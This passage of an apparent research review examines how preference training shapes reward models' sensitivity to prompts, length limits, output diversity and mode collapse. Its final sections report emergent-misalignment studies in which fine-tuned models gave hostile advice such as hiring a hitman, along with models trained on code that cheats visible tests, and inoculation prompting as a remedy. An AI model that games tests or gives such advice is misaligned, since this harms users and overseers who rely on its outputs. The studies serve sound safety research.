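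Mao and colleagues tried this on a dataset they built so that the longer answer won 80% of the time. Under ordinary training, the prompt-free gap quickly grew in favour of longer answers, even in pairs where the shorter answer was better. With the selected data, most of the gap came from the prompt-related part, and average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 50.6% to 55.8%. On an unmodified public dataset, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B improved from 63% to 72%, and one built on Mistral 7B from 55% to 64%. These scores support the explanation only indirectly, because RewardBench tests whether a model ranks answers correctly, not whether its ranking depends on the prompt.

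Another of their datasets contained the reversed pairs that ordinary data lacks. For half of the original comparisons, they added a copy with the labels swapped and a sentence in the prompt asking for an answer "as short as possible" or "as long as possible", whichever made the losing answer the right one. After ordinary training on this dataset, the gaps in a model with 1 billion parameters still depended little on the prompt, although by the earlier argument the reversed pairs should have forced the model to use it. The gaps now favoured the answers that had originally lost. Accuracy on RewardBench was 46.4%, compared with 52.0% after training on the original data alone. Selecting the data raised it to 51.6%. A solution that ignores the prompt fits reversed pairs poorly, but a small model may still fail to find a better one.

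*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) has the same goal but trains the reward model to score answers higher when they match the intention behind the prompt.

### Prompts that call for the other answer

A sharper test than a random prompt is one under which the other answer becomes the right one.

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) ran this sharper version on 24 reward models. For each of 1,097 tasks, they had language models write four answers in styles that differed in features such as formality, length and technical detail. For each answer, they then had a model write a prompt that made that answer the best of the four. For example, if the question is what "armed robbery" means, a terse, formal answer suits a prompt asking for a precise legal definition, while a chatty one suits a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers.

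A scorer whose preferences don't depend on the prompt would get exactly half of the pairwise comparisons right, because it would pick the same answer under both prompts and be right under one of them. It would pick the best of the four answers 25% of the time.

| Scorer | Right answer of two | Right answer of four |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the prompt | 50% | 25% |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 55% | 31% |
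| Tülu 3 8B reward model | 63% | 39% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70% | 49% |

Skywork's model had the highest pairwise accuracy of the 24, at 70%. This means that its preference must have reversed correctly with the prompt in at least 40% of pairs, and may have stayed the same in up to 60%. For the DPO-trained Tülu 3, used here as a scorer, the corresponding figures are at least 11% and up to 89%. These figures are a rough guide, because some errors probably come from misjudging the style a prompt calls for, and because language models wrote all the prompts and answers. Still, they suggest that preferences in current reward models depend only partly on the prompt, and that the preferences DPO builds into a model may depend on it less.

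Tülu 3's low score is surprising because the model's preference data included many comparisons about following instructions. But those comparisons mostly concerned precise constraints, and the styles Zhou and Li tested are vaguer. A model can also write in a requested style without being good at scoring other models' attempts at it.

Not all dependence on the prompt is useful. Skywork's model is sensitive to paraphrase. When Zhou and Li reworded a prompt without changing its meaning, the model ranked the four answers the same way under all three wordings only 58% of the time. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) finds that the same reward model scores an identical answer about 0.24 points higher on average when the prompt mentions a white or male person instead of a black or female one. A constant shift like this is part of $c(x)$, so it cancels in preference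 training.

### Length limits

Length is the best-known candidate for a preference that doesn't depend on the prompt. People and language models tend to pick the longer of two answers, and training on their choices tends to make models write longer answers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) still lists length among the irrelevant features that standard reward models can learn.

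If this preference were strong enough, tuned models would exceed explicit word limits. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), by researchers at Meta and New York University, tested this by adding a word limit to 802 ordinary requests. Each limit was the length of the shortest of three strong models' answers to the same request without a limit. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit 49% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 37%, but Llama 3 8B Instruct only 7%. These models are now old. Their developers also trained them on different and mostly unpublished data, so the rates can't show that preference training caused the failures.

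The researchers also ran a controlled comparison. They started with 3,200 human-ranked pairs of answers, in which the longer answer won 64% of the time when the lengths differed by at least ten words. They trained one copy of each model on these pairs alone, and another on the same pairs plus versions with a word limit in the prompt. Some limits allowed both answers, so the original winner still won. Others fell between the two lengths, so the shorter answer won even if it had originally lost.

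| Starting model | Before | Plain DPO | DPO with length instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B base | 62.6% | 65.8% | 7.1% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 28.2% | 15.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3 8B base | 71.6% | 58.1% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 7.0% | 7.1% | 3.1% |

(The entries are the share of answers that exceeded the limit. The base models also went through SFT before DPO.)

Plain DPO didn't generally make models worse at keeping to length limits. Violations rose by 3 percentage points in one model, barely changed in another and fell in the other two. This is evidence that preference data without instructions doesn't always erode instruction-following, although these pairs favoured longer responses only mildly. Plain DPO didn't reliably reduce violations either, whereas adding length instructions cut them sharply in every model.

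The improvement held for limits much tighter than most of those in training. When the researchers cut the limits to a tenth of their original size, the Llama 2 base model trained with length instructions exceeded them less than 10% of the time, while the model trained with plain DPO almost always exceeded them. The prompts stated every limit in the same sentence in training and testing, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would follow a limit worded differently.

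### When the prompt leaves out the reason

In all these tests, the prompt contained the information the model needed, but prompts often omit some of it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects which answer people prefer but isn't given to the reward model. A fixed prompt creates hidden context whenever the people comparing answers want different things that the prompt doesn't specify.

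Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of comparisons favour the answer that leaves it out, the best-fitting reward gap is $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.4 points. At a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum derived earlier multiplies the odds in favour of leaving it out by $4^{10}$, or about a million. Mentioning the grant might help the students who need it far more than it bothers everyone else, but comparisons don't record how strongly each person preferred an answer.

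Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this. With enough data, and with every pair of answers equally likely to be compared, the learned reward ranks answers by Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the probability that it beats another answer, averaged over all alternatives and hidden contexts. Reading the prompt more carefully can't undo this averaging, because the prompt doesn't indicate whose preference applies.

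They also measured the effect in a real dataset from Anthropic. In half of its comparisons, people had chosen the more helpful answer, and in the other half the less harmful one, but a reward model trained on all of them gets no label showing which criterion applied. They trained models that estimate a range of possible scores for each answer, then calculated the share of the variation in scores that the visible text explained. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined.

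On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply 4% of the time when trained only on harmlessness data, and 25% of the time when trained on the combined data. Ranking answers by a pessimistic estimate from the range of possible scores lowered the 25% to 13%, with only a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. A more direct remedy would be to state the criterion in the prompt so that the model could condition on it.

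### Preferences that should ignore the prompt

Some prompt-free preferences are desirable. People nearly always want grammatical sentences and accurate facts, whatever they ask, and a model would be worse if it had to learn this separately for every kind of prompt. Mao and colleagues describe large prompt-free gaps as prejudice, which is too harsh a word for preferences like these. Some of the benefit of preference training may come from such preferences, which would help explain why Bunny did as well without the images.

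A preference that doesn't depend on the prompt becomes a problem when it overrides an instruction that conflicts with it. If a teacher asks for a paragraph full of grammatical errors for students to correct, the model should write one, even if it prefers grammatical text by default. As in the worked example, the instruction only has to affect the output more than the default preference does.

The length experiments illustrate the difference between weakening a preference and teaching exceptions to it. For the Llama 2 base model, a version of DPO that penalizes long answers shortened the average answer to requests without a limit from 211 words to 187, but the model still exceeded explicit limits 45% of the time. The model trained with length instructions averaged 220 words when there was no limit, but exceeded explicit limits only 7% of the time.

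## Whether less varied answers mean a weaker response to instructions

When someone asks a chatbot for a joke about coffee five times, it may tell the same joke each time. This is called mode collapse, and it remains common. *PRISM* (2026) describes post-trained models whose answers concentrate on a small set of familiar ones. Mode collapse doesn't by itself show that a model has become less sensitive to what people ask for, though critics of preference training often cite it as proof. Some experiments have found that models lost both variety and sensitivity to instructions.

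### Variety and steerability

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of variety. Per-input diversity is the variety among many answers to one prompt, averaged over prompts. Across-input diversity is the variety among answers to many different prompts, with one answer per prompt.

Entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, gives an exact relation between the two:

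$$H(Y) = H(Y \mid X) + I(X;Y)$$

$H(Y)$ is the variety across prompts and $H(Y \mid X)$ the average variety within a prompt. The remaining term, $I(X;Y)$, is the mutual information, or how much the prompt reveals about the answer. Steerability depends on this last term, provided the prompts differ only in their instructions. (Prompts on different topics won't do, because a model that answers tax questions with tax advice has high mutual information even if it ignores every request for brevity.)

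The model of long and short answers from earlier shows how the quantities come apart. Leave out the training prompt, so that the log-odds of a long answer are $a + b\,u$, and compare three settings:

| Setting | No instruction | "Be detailed" | "Be brief" | Variety within prompts | Variety across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a=5$, $b=10$ | 99% | over 99.9% | 0.7% | 0.03 bits | 1.00 bits |
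| $a=0$, $b=0$ | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits |
| $a=5$, $b=0$ | 99% | 99% | 99% | 0.06 bits | 0.06 bits |

(The percentages are the probability of a long answer. The variety columns assume an equal mix of the two instructions.)

With $a=5$ and $b=10$, the model almost always writes a long answer by default and still obeys both instructions more than 99% of the time. With both coefficients at zero, its answers split evenly between the two options, which is as varied as they can be, and instructions have no effect. The top and bottom rows have the same default, so sampling answers to the neutral prompt can't show which of the two models produced them.

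Real models can behave like the top row. Dierking and colleagues raised the steerability of their one-sided Llama models from near zero to over 90% with a little further training, and the models largely kept their trained default.

### What RLHF did to summaries

People suspected that RLHF pushes models toward one style, whatever the input, before most of the measurements were made. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 blog post, showed OpenAI's text-davinci-002 giving very similar responses when repeatedly asked "are bugs real?" That model turned out to have been trained with supervised fine-tuning rather than RLHF. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a reply written at the company Conjecture, could not reproduce the results in text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF.

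Kirk and colleagues then ran a controlled comparison. They trained a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measured how much the summaries varied in phrasing, in meaning (the distance between their numerical representations), and in logic (how often they contradicted each other instead of agreeing).

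RLHF made the summaries of a single post much less varied in phrasing and meaning. Variety across posts also fell, but by much less. The measure of logical variety showed no meaningful difference in either case. Kirk and colleagues present the drop across posts as the first rigorous evidence that RLHF makes a model's outputs more alike even when the inputs differ.

The relative sizes of the two drops suggest that sensitivity increased. If variety within prompts falls by more than variety across prompts, the entropy relation implies that $I(X;Y)$ has risen, so the summary depends more on the post than before. This is only suggestive, because the researchers' measures are not entropies and don't add up in this way. But their results give no sign that the model had stopped responding to its input.

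They also tested a separate set of models on general instructions. The RLHF model generalized much better than the SFT model to requests with several steps, which were unlike its training data. In initial tests, they found no meaningful difference in variety between these models, possibly because the measures suit short texts. The results therefore don't show whether the RLHF model generalized better despite a loss of variety.

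### Why the objective favours a few answers

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that mode collapse is often the optimal solution to the training objective. At the optimum given earlier, the log-odds between two answers shift by the gap in their rewards divided by $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common choice, a reward gap of 0.1 gives odds of more than $10^{43}$ to 1 between two answers that the reference model found equally likely. If the rewards are equal, as when a program marks every correct solution with a 1, the odds stay the same as in the reference model. A correct but unusual solution that was 100 times less likely than the standard one stays 100 times less likely at any value of $\beta$. Removing the penalty doesn't help either, because the optimum then puts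 all the probability on the single best answer, if there is one (*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, 2022).

Human raters may add a further push. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people prefer familiar, predictable text even when it is no better, which adds a term $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ to the reward. Among answers of equal merit, the optimum is then proportional to

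$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 2, so a joke that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. With $\beta = 0.01$ the exponent is 11, and the same joke becomes about 2,000 times as likely. To test for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings and found that raters judged the more predictable answer more helpful. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. These estimates use the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

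The optimum implies that a heavier KL penalty should restore the reference model's variety, but when Kirk and colleagues raised the penalty, variety within prompts fell further. The optimum also treats each prompt separately, while *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that narrowing spreads between prompts. There, reinforcement learning reduced the number of different answers a model tried even on questions where no correct answer had yet earned a reward. The narrowing presumably spread from solved questions to unsolved ones through the shared weights.

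A loss of variety does not by itself make a model worse at following instructions. Training amplifies whatever the reward favours for a given prompt. If the prompt says "be brief", a reward that favours short answers makes the model follow the instruction more, and one that favours long answers makes it follow the instruction less, but the loss of variety is much the same in both cases. The effect on steerability depends on how well the learned preference reflects the prompt.

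GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy fits this account. For every answer above a quality threshold, they replace the reward with

$$\bar r(x,y) = r(x,z) + \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $z$ is one good answer that serves as an anchor. The added term cancels the reference model's bias, so the optimum gives all the good answers equal probability. They report gains in both quality and variety for language models and for models that design molecules. If the reward already marks disobedient answers as bad, this method should add variety only among answers that follow the instruction.

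### Where in training the variety disappears

Mode collapse in a finished assistant doesn't necessarily come from preference training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced it through the training stages of Olmo 3, an open model family with public checkpoints after each stage. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 models of 7 billion parameters each, on 15 tasks, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

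| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

(The changes are percentages of the base model's variety.)

The Think version is a reasoning model. Its SFT data came from only two larger models, and it lost most of its variety during SFT, before DPO began. The Instruct version was trained on a wider range of sources and still had a good deal of variety when DPO began, and DPO removed more of it. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to the state of each model at the start of DPO. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after Think's own SFT, so the −38 is the loss that remained after a partial recovery. RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

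The Think model gives less varied answers than the RL-Zero models but follows instructions better, scoring 79% to their 49% on IFEval, a benchmark of checkable constraints. Much of that gap must reflect practice, since RL-Zero had no SFT to teach it the assistant's role, and the training data overlapped with IFEval's prompts. But the comparison rules out a simple rule that more varied models respond better to instructions. Among answers that met IFEval's constraints, 83% of the overall drop in variety remained, so most of the narrowing came from the model settling on fewer ways of following instructions, rather than from the loss of wrong answers.

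One RL-Zero model trained only on rewards for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, so a model can learn to follow instructions without becoming repetitive.

The loss of variety is more troubling where there is no right answer. On a set of questions about contested values, the Think version lost 78% of its variety. In story writing, the effective number of different stories among 16 samples fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. However, a judge model preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

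### Learning a person's views from examples

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that post-training reduces both the variety of a model's answers and its steerability. The paper studies a form of steering in which the prompt has to override the model's default predictions. For example, the prompt might describe a survey and list one person's answers to several questions, and the model must predict that person's next answer. A model that keeps predicting typical answers will do badly on people who answer unusually.

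Their collection, Spectrum Suite, has more than 90 such tasks from over 40 sources. The tasks cover individual opinions, draws from numerical distributions, and texts of a particular kind, such as poems in a set form. The researchers compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B. They tried three prompt formats on each instruction-tuned model and kept its best result.

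| Tasks | Comparisons | Accuracy fell | No clear change | Accuracy rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 76 | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| General capability | 24 | 2 | 13 | 8 |

(Each comparison is one task in one model family. The published counts fall one short of the total in both rows.)

Two of the seven gains on steering tasks were in predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, which is close to what post-training teaches. The capability tasks used the same format, with examples in the prompt, so the instruction-tuned models had not lost the general ability to use examples. The losses were mostly in tasks where the examples had to change the model's expectations.

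The damage looks far worse when measured by loss, which depends on the probability a model gives to the correct output. On multiple-choice and similar tasks, the instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models did worse in all 50 comparisons. On free-text tasks, instruction-tuned models did worse in 117 of 144 comparisons and better in 2.

However, loss can rise either because a model has become less steerable or because it has become overconfident. A model that is 99% sure of one answer has a high loss whenever a person chooses another, even if its best guess is as good as before. On individual responses to the World Values Survey, instruction tuning lowered Gemma's accuracy only from 42.1% to 40.4%, but raised its loss from 1.50 to 4.10. This means the typical probability it gave to the person's real answer fell from about 22% to under 2%. Most of this is overconfidence, or mode collapse. Accuracy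 is better evidence of lost steerability, and on this survey it fell by about 2 points or less in all three model families.

Even accuracy depends on more than steerability. A model can predict a person's answers badly because it learns little from the examples, or because its predictions were further from people's answers before it saw any. Instruction tuning did worsen these initial predictions. When the researchers gave models only a description and compared their answer probabilities with human responses, the instruction-tuned versions were further off on nearly every dataset and model. Separating the two causes would require measuring how much each added example improves the prediction.

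The comparison also covers all of post-training, not just preference training, and the companies keep most of the data private. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that post-training may create expectations too strong for examples to override, or may overemphasize tasks with one right answer. Their results are compatible with damage from one-sided comparisons under fixed prompts, but can't show that such comparisons caused it.

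Another of their tests is evidence against treating varied answers as a sign that a model follows instructions. They wrote 22 tasks that each have many valid answers, and sampled 100 answers per task. Given only a description of the task, the instruction-tuned models produced valid answers more than 70% of the time, though only about 5% of Gemma's valid answers were distinct. The base models gave more varied answers, but less than 20% of them were valid.

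### Training a model to spread its answers

Sorensen and colleagues propose a remedy called Spectrum Tuning, a form of SFT on sequences from part of their collection. Each sequence has a task description followed by many outputs in random order, and only the outputs count toward the loss. The model must predict the first output from the description alone, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits. For later outputs, it can lower the loss by using the earlier ones. For example, if the description is only "one person's survey answers" and a run of conservative answers follows, the model's predictions should start broad and then lean conservative.

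The researchers start from the base model rather than the assistant. They leave the description out of a fifth of the sequences, which forces the model to rely on the examples. They train on the data only once, since repeated passes would make the model more likely to memorize single answers.

On tasks from sources held out of training, the tuned models had lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy improved in 3, worsened in 2 and showed no clear change in 10. So the method mostly keeps the base model's ability to learn from examples and makes its probabilities more realistic. The gain in variety over instruction-tuned models was much larger. Given only a description, the tuned Gemma produced 40.5 distinct valid answers per 100 samples, compared with 6.2 for the instruction-tuned version. For Llama, the figures were 37.4 and 24.0.

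The type of training data mattered. Models trained on tasks with a single right answer averaged 12.7 distinct valid answers, compared with 21.8 for models trained on the same amount of data from Spectrum Suite. The instruction-tuned model's narrow range of answers was not permanent. Training it on Spectrum Suite raised its average from 11.7 to 33.4, close to the 36.7 reached from the base model.

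However, the tuned models generally did worse than instruction-tuned models on standard benchmarks, and on open-ended chat prompts they often missed exact demands such as "In five words". A model can therefore gain variety and become better at learning from examples while remaining poor at following explicit instructions. Steerability includes both abilities, so a result about examples in the prompt doesn't necessarily apply to direct commands.

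### Asking for several answers at once

A user can recover much of the lost variety without any training. In Verbalized Sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues' paper of the same name, the user replaces "Tell me a joke about coffee" with a request for five jokes and the probability of each. The researchers argue that a collapsed model's most likely response still depends on the prompt, so a request for one joke produces a stock joke, while a request for a distribution of jokes produces a varied list.

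*Verbalized Sampling* compares three ways of asking, with 30 answers per topic each time:

| Task | One at a time | Lists of five | Lists of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

(The scores measure differences in meaning, averaged over several commercial and open models. The maximum is 100.)

Most of the improvement came from asking for a list, and the stated probabilities added less. Human ratings of the jokes' variety followed the same pattern, at 1.83 out of 4 for single requests, 2.93 for plain lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from the probabilities. When asked for up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers when simply asked for all of them and 87% when asked for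 answers with probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92% and 94%, respectively.

In one test, Verbalized Sampling, which rewords the request, recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude from Olmo 3 that changes at the time of use can't fix the collapse in variety by themselves. But the change they tested was switching off the model's written reasoning, and there was no reason to expect that to widen the range of answers. Their conclusion is too broad if rewording the request can restore most of the variety that seemed lost.

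These results are also direct evidence that a model whose answers to one prompt had collapsed was still steerable in one respect, since it followed instructions about how varied to be. Its behaviour changed with the meaning of the request: when the researchers asked for answers with probabilities below a given threshold, variety rose as they lowered the threshold.

If a model gives varied answers when asked for several, that doesn't show it will follow an instruction that conflicts with a trained preference. Preference training rarely penalizes lists, so a request for five jokes doesn't require anything the model has learned to avoid. A model asked for five short essays could write five very different ones and still make them all long. Testing for this failure requires an instruction that calls for the kind of answer rated worse in training.

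### Setting the mix of perspectives

Stance-distribution matching, a training method from Dierking and colleagues, deals with the narrow default directly. A developer specifies a target $q(s \mid x)$, which gives the share of answers that should express each perspective $s$, for prompts on which people reasonably disagree. Let $p_\pi(s \mid x)$ be the share the model actually produces. With $\beta$ as the weight of the usual penalty, the objective for one prompt is

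$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\pi\,\|\,q\big)$$

The last term penalizes the model for departing from the target mix, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Dierking and colleagues prove that the best solution differs from that of ordinary RLHF only in how often each perspective appears. The relative probabilities of answers that express the same perspective don't change, so a reward for clear writing would still favour the clearest argument on each side.

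They also prove that the resulting mix is a compromise between the RLHF mix and the target:

$$p^*(s \mid x) \propto p_{\text{RLHF}}(s \mid x)^{1-\alpha}\, q(s \mid x)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda}{\beta+\lambda}$$

In the earlier example, one extra point of reward at $\beta = 0.1$ gave odds of about 22,000 to 1. If the two answers express different perspectives and the target is even, the odds fall to 148 to 1 with $\lambda = 0.1$ and to 2.7 to 1 with $\lambda = 0.9$. In the second case, the less rewarded perspective appears in 27% of answers. For a fixed $\lambda$, the odds in this example never exceed $e^{1/\lambda}$, so weakening the KL penalty can no longer drive that perspective's share to zero.

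In practice, one language model judges which prompts raise the disagreement, and another places each sampled answer on a scale between the two sides. Estimating the mix for each prompt would take many samples, so the method pools the ratings from all relevant prompts and compares their mix with the target. Pooling protects variety across prompts rather than within each one, so a model could give the same one-sided answer every time to each question and still match an even target, as long as it took one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest. Dierking and colleagues think variety across prompts is arguably the more natural goal, since users need perspectives to appear in the right proportions across requests more than they need a different stance each time they repeat one.

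In a preliminary test, they started from a Llama 3 8B model after supervised fine-tuning, rewarded one side of one cultural dimension, and set a target mix for another. In both settings they tried, the model's default moved to the rewarded side on the first dimension and closer to the target on the second. They leave open whether the method also preserves steerability.

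## What decides whether narrow training spreads

No training set covers every prompt, so a model's behaviour on the rest depends on how it generalizes. In the worked example, training could raise the odds of long answers by increasing $a$, which applies everywhere, or $g$, which applies only under the training prompt, and the training objective was the same either way. But experiments, mostly with SFT, have found some conditions under which the effects of narrow training spread widely and others under which they mostly don't.

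### From insecure code to hostile answers

A striking case of spread is emergent misalignment, which Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. In their original 2025 experiment, they used SFT to train GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for coding help, each answered only with code that had a security flaw. The requests never mentioned security, and the answers never pointed out the flaw.

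The trained model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new coding requests, as intended. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of questions unrelated to code 20% of the time. For example, it advised a user fed up with their husband to consider hiring a hitman. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers. After the same training, the rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

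The researchers trained three other models for comparison. One learned from secure code, and another learned to comply with harmful requests. A third learned from the same insecure code, but in its data the users asked for insecure code, for example for teaching purposes. None of them became misaligned in a similar way. The third model matters most here because its training answers were the same, so the difference must come from the prompts. (The protection wasn't complete, since Dubiński and colleagues later found some misalignment when a question mentioned a class.)

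When misalignment spreads, it spreads unevenly. Betley and colleagues also trained GPT-4o to continue number sequences, using 14,927 examples written by a model told to be evil. The sequences often contained numbers such as 666. The trained model gave misaligned answers more often when the format of a test question was closer to that of the training data.

The exact rates are uncertain. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds that the effect is highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. In its experiments, the length of the training answers largely explained why a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

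### Forcing a model to learn only the narrow lesson

A model trained on bad medical advice could fit the data by giving bad medical advice and otherwise staying the same. In *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) investigated why models don't learn this narrow solution. After supervised fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, their model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

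They first tried adding good advice on other subjects to the training data. The model still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice, and with less than that it learned neither the narrow behaviour nor the general one effectively. This seems to conflict with Dubiński and colleagues' experiment, in which adding a little ordinary chat removed nearly all the general misalignment caused by training on insecure code. The experiments used different models, but the data may also explain the conflict. Code looks very different from chat, while medical advice looks much like other advice, so it may be harder for a model to learn to limit the bad behaviour to medical questions.

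A KL penalty worked where mixing had failed. While training on the bad medical advice, the researchers penalized the model for departing from the original chat model on a separate set of texts about other subjects. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. When the researchers trained a single vector to add to the activations, the most effective narrow version needed a penalty weight of one million. (That number depends on how the two losses are scaled, so it can't be compared directly with a $\beta$ in preference training.)

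The effect of a KL penalty seems to depend heavily on which prompts a developer computes it on. As noted earlier, an explicit KL penalty on the training responses did not measurably preserve a model's knowledge in other areas. In the worked example, a penalty on prompts without the training cue acts only on $a$, so it pushes the rise into $g$. The standard penalty on the training prompts can't do this.

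### Why the general solution is easier to learn

Turner, Soligo and colleagues compared the general and narrow solutions. The general solution reached a lower loss on the medical training data with a smaller change to the weights. It was also more stable, because adding random noise to the trained weights raised its loss more slowly than the narrow solution's. When the researchers removed the KL penalty and continued training a narrow model, it became generally misaligned.

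Surprisingly, a model trained to be bad at everything fits medical data better than one trained to be bad only at medicine. In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers suggested that this is because a narrow model has to recognize medical questions, and the SFT loss penalizes each miss heavily. Suppose a general model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9 on every medical question, while a narrow model gives it 0.95 on the 19 questions out of 20 that it recognizes and 0.001 on the one it misses. The narrow model's average probability is slightly higher, but its average loss is 0.39, compared with 0.11 for the general model.

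A reader objected that models are good at recognizing medical questions and could treat doubtful cases as medical. The objection is fair, and the explanation is still a hypothesis. If the explanation is right, DPO should favour the general solution less strongly than SFT does. A missed question adds 6.9 to the loss in the SFT example, but a pair on which a DPO-trained model hasn't moved from its reference adds only 0.69.

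In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for narrow solutions by varying the learning schedule instead of adding a penalty. They found no strong run that was better aligned on general questions with a similar or lower training loss. They also found that training shifted the model's activations in similar directions on training and test prompts. The shifts tended to be more similar where the activations on the two kinds of prompt already overlapped more. This fits the earlier account that an update on one prompt affects another more when the network represents the two similarly.

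### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Changing the training prompts can also limit the spread. One such method, inoculation prompting, adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the prompts during training only. Two groups published it in October 2025.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answers to grade-school maths problems in Spanish, all in capital letters. A model trained on these answers also uses Spanish and capitals on unrelated requests. To prevent the Spanish from spreading, they put a system prompt such as "You always speak in Spanish" above every training example, applied supervised fine-tuning as usual, and tested the model without that prompt. GPT-4.1 then almost never used Spanish on ordinary chat requests, but still often wrote in capitals. When the training prompt was about capitals instead, the model wrote in Spanish and almost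 never used capitals.

The researchers give exact figures for Qwen2.5-7B, which they trained on about 2,000 examples:

| Trait named in the training prompt | Capitals only, plain test | Spanish only, plain test | Capitals only, concise test | Spanish only, concise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| Spanish | 35% | 4% | 75% | 0% |
| Capitals | 0% | 100% | 0% | 96% |

(The plain test used the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", and the concise test added "Be concise". The remaining answers showed both traits or neither.)

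The method separated two traits that appeared together in every training example, although it removed capitals better than it removed Spanish. In GPT-4.1, the Spanish prompt made the model less likely to learn to write in capitals. Tan and colleagues did not find this side effect in Qwen.

The method also reduces emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, on answers that game a grading rule, and on unpopular tastes in art and music, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. All three datasets made the model generally misaligned, even though the one about tastes contained nothing harmful. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" sharply reduced the misalignment in each case. The models still wrote insecure code or expressed odd tastes without the prompt, perhaps because it described malice in general rather than the specific habit.

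In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models still learn useful skills this way. In one of their four settings, they used SFT to train a Qwen 2 base model on code that passed the visible test but failed on other inputs. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model solved more problems correctly than before training, even though every training answer was a cheat. The model had presumably learned Python syntax and how to follow the format without learning to cheat by default.

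### Why naming the behaviour helps

Both groups propose that training has little left to change if the prompt already makes the model produce the behavior shown in the training answers.

The worked example shows this with numbers. The SFT loss for a long target answer is $-\log P(\text{long})$, and its slope with respect to the log-odds $z$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}}{\partial z} = -\big(1 - P(\text{long})\big)$$

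With a prompt that doesn't mention length, the model starts with a 50% chance of giving a long answer, so the error signal is 0.5. With the instruction "be detailed", that chance starts at 88%, so the signal is only 0.12.

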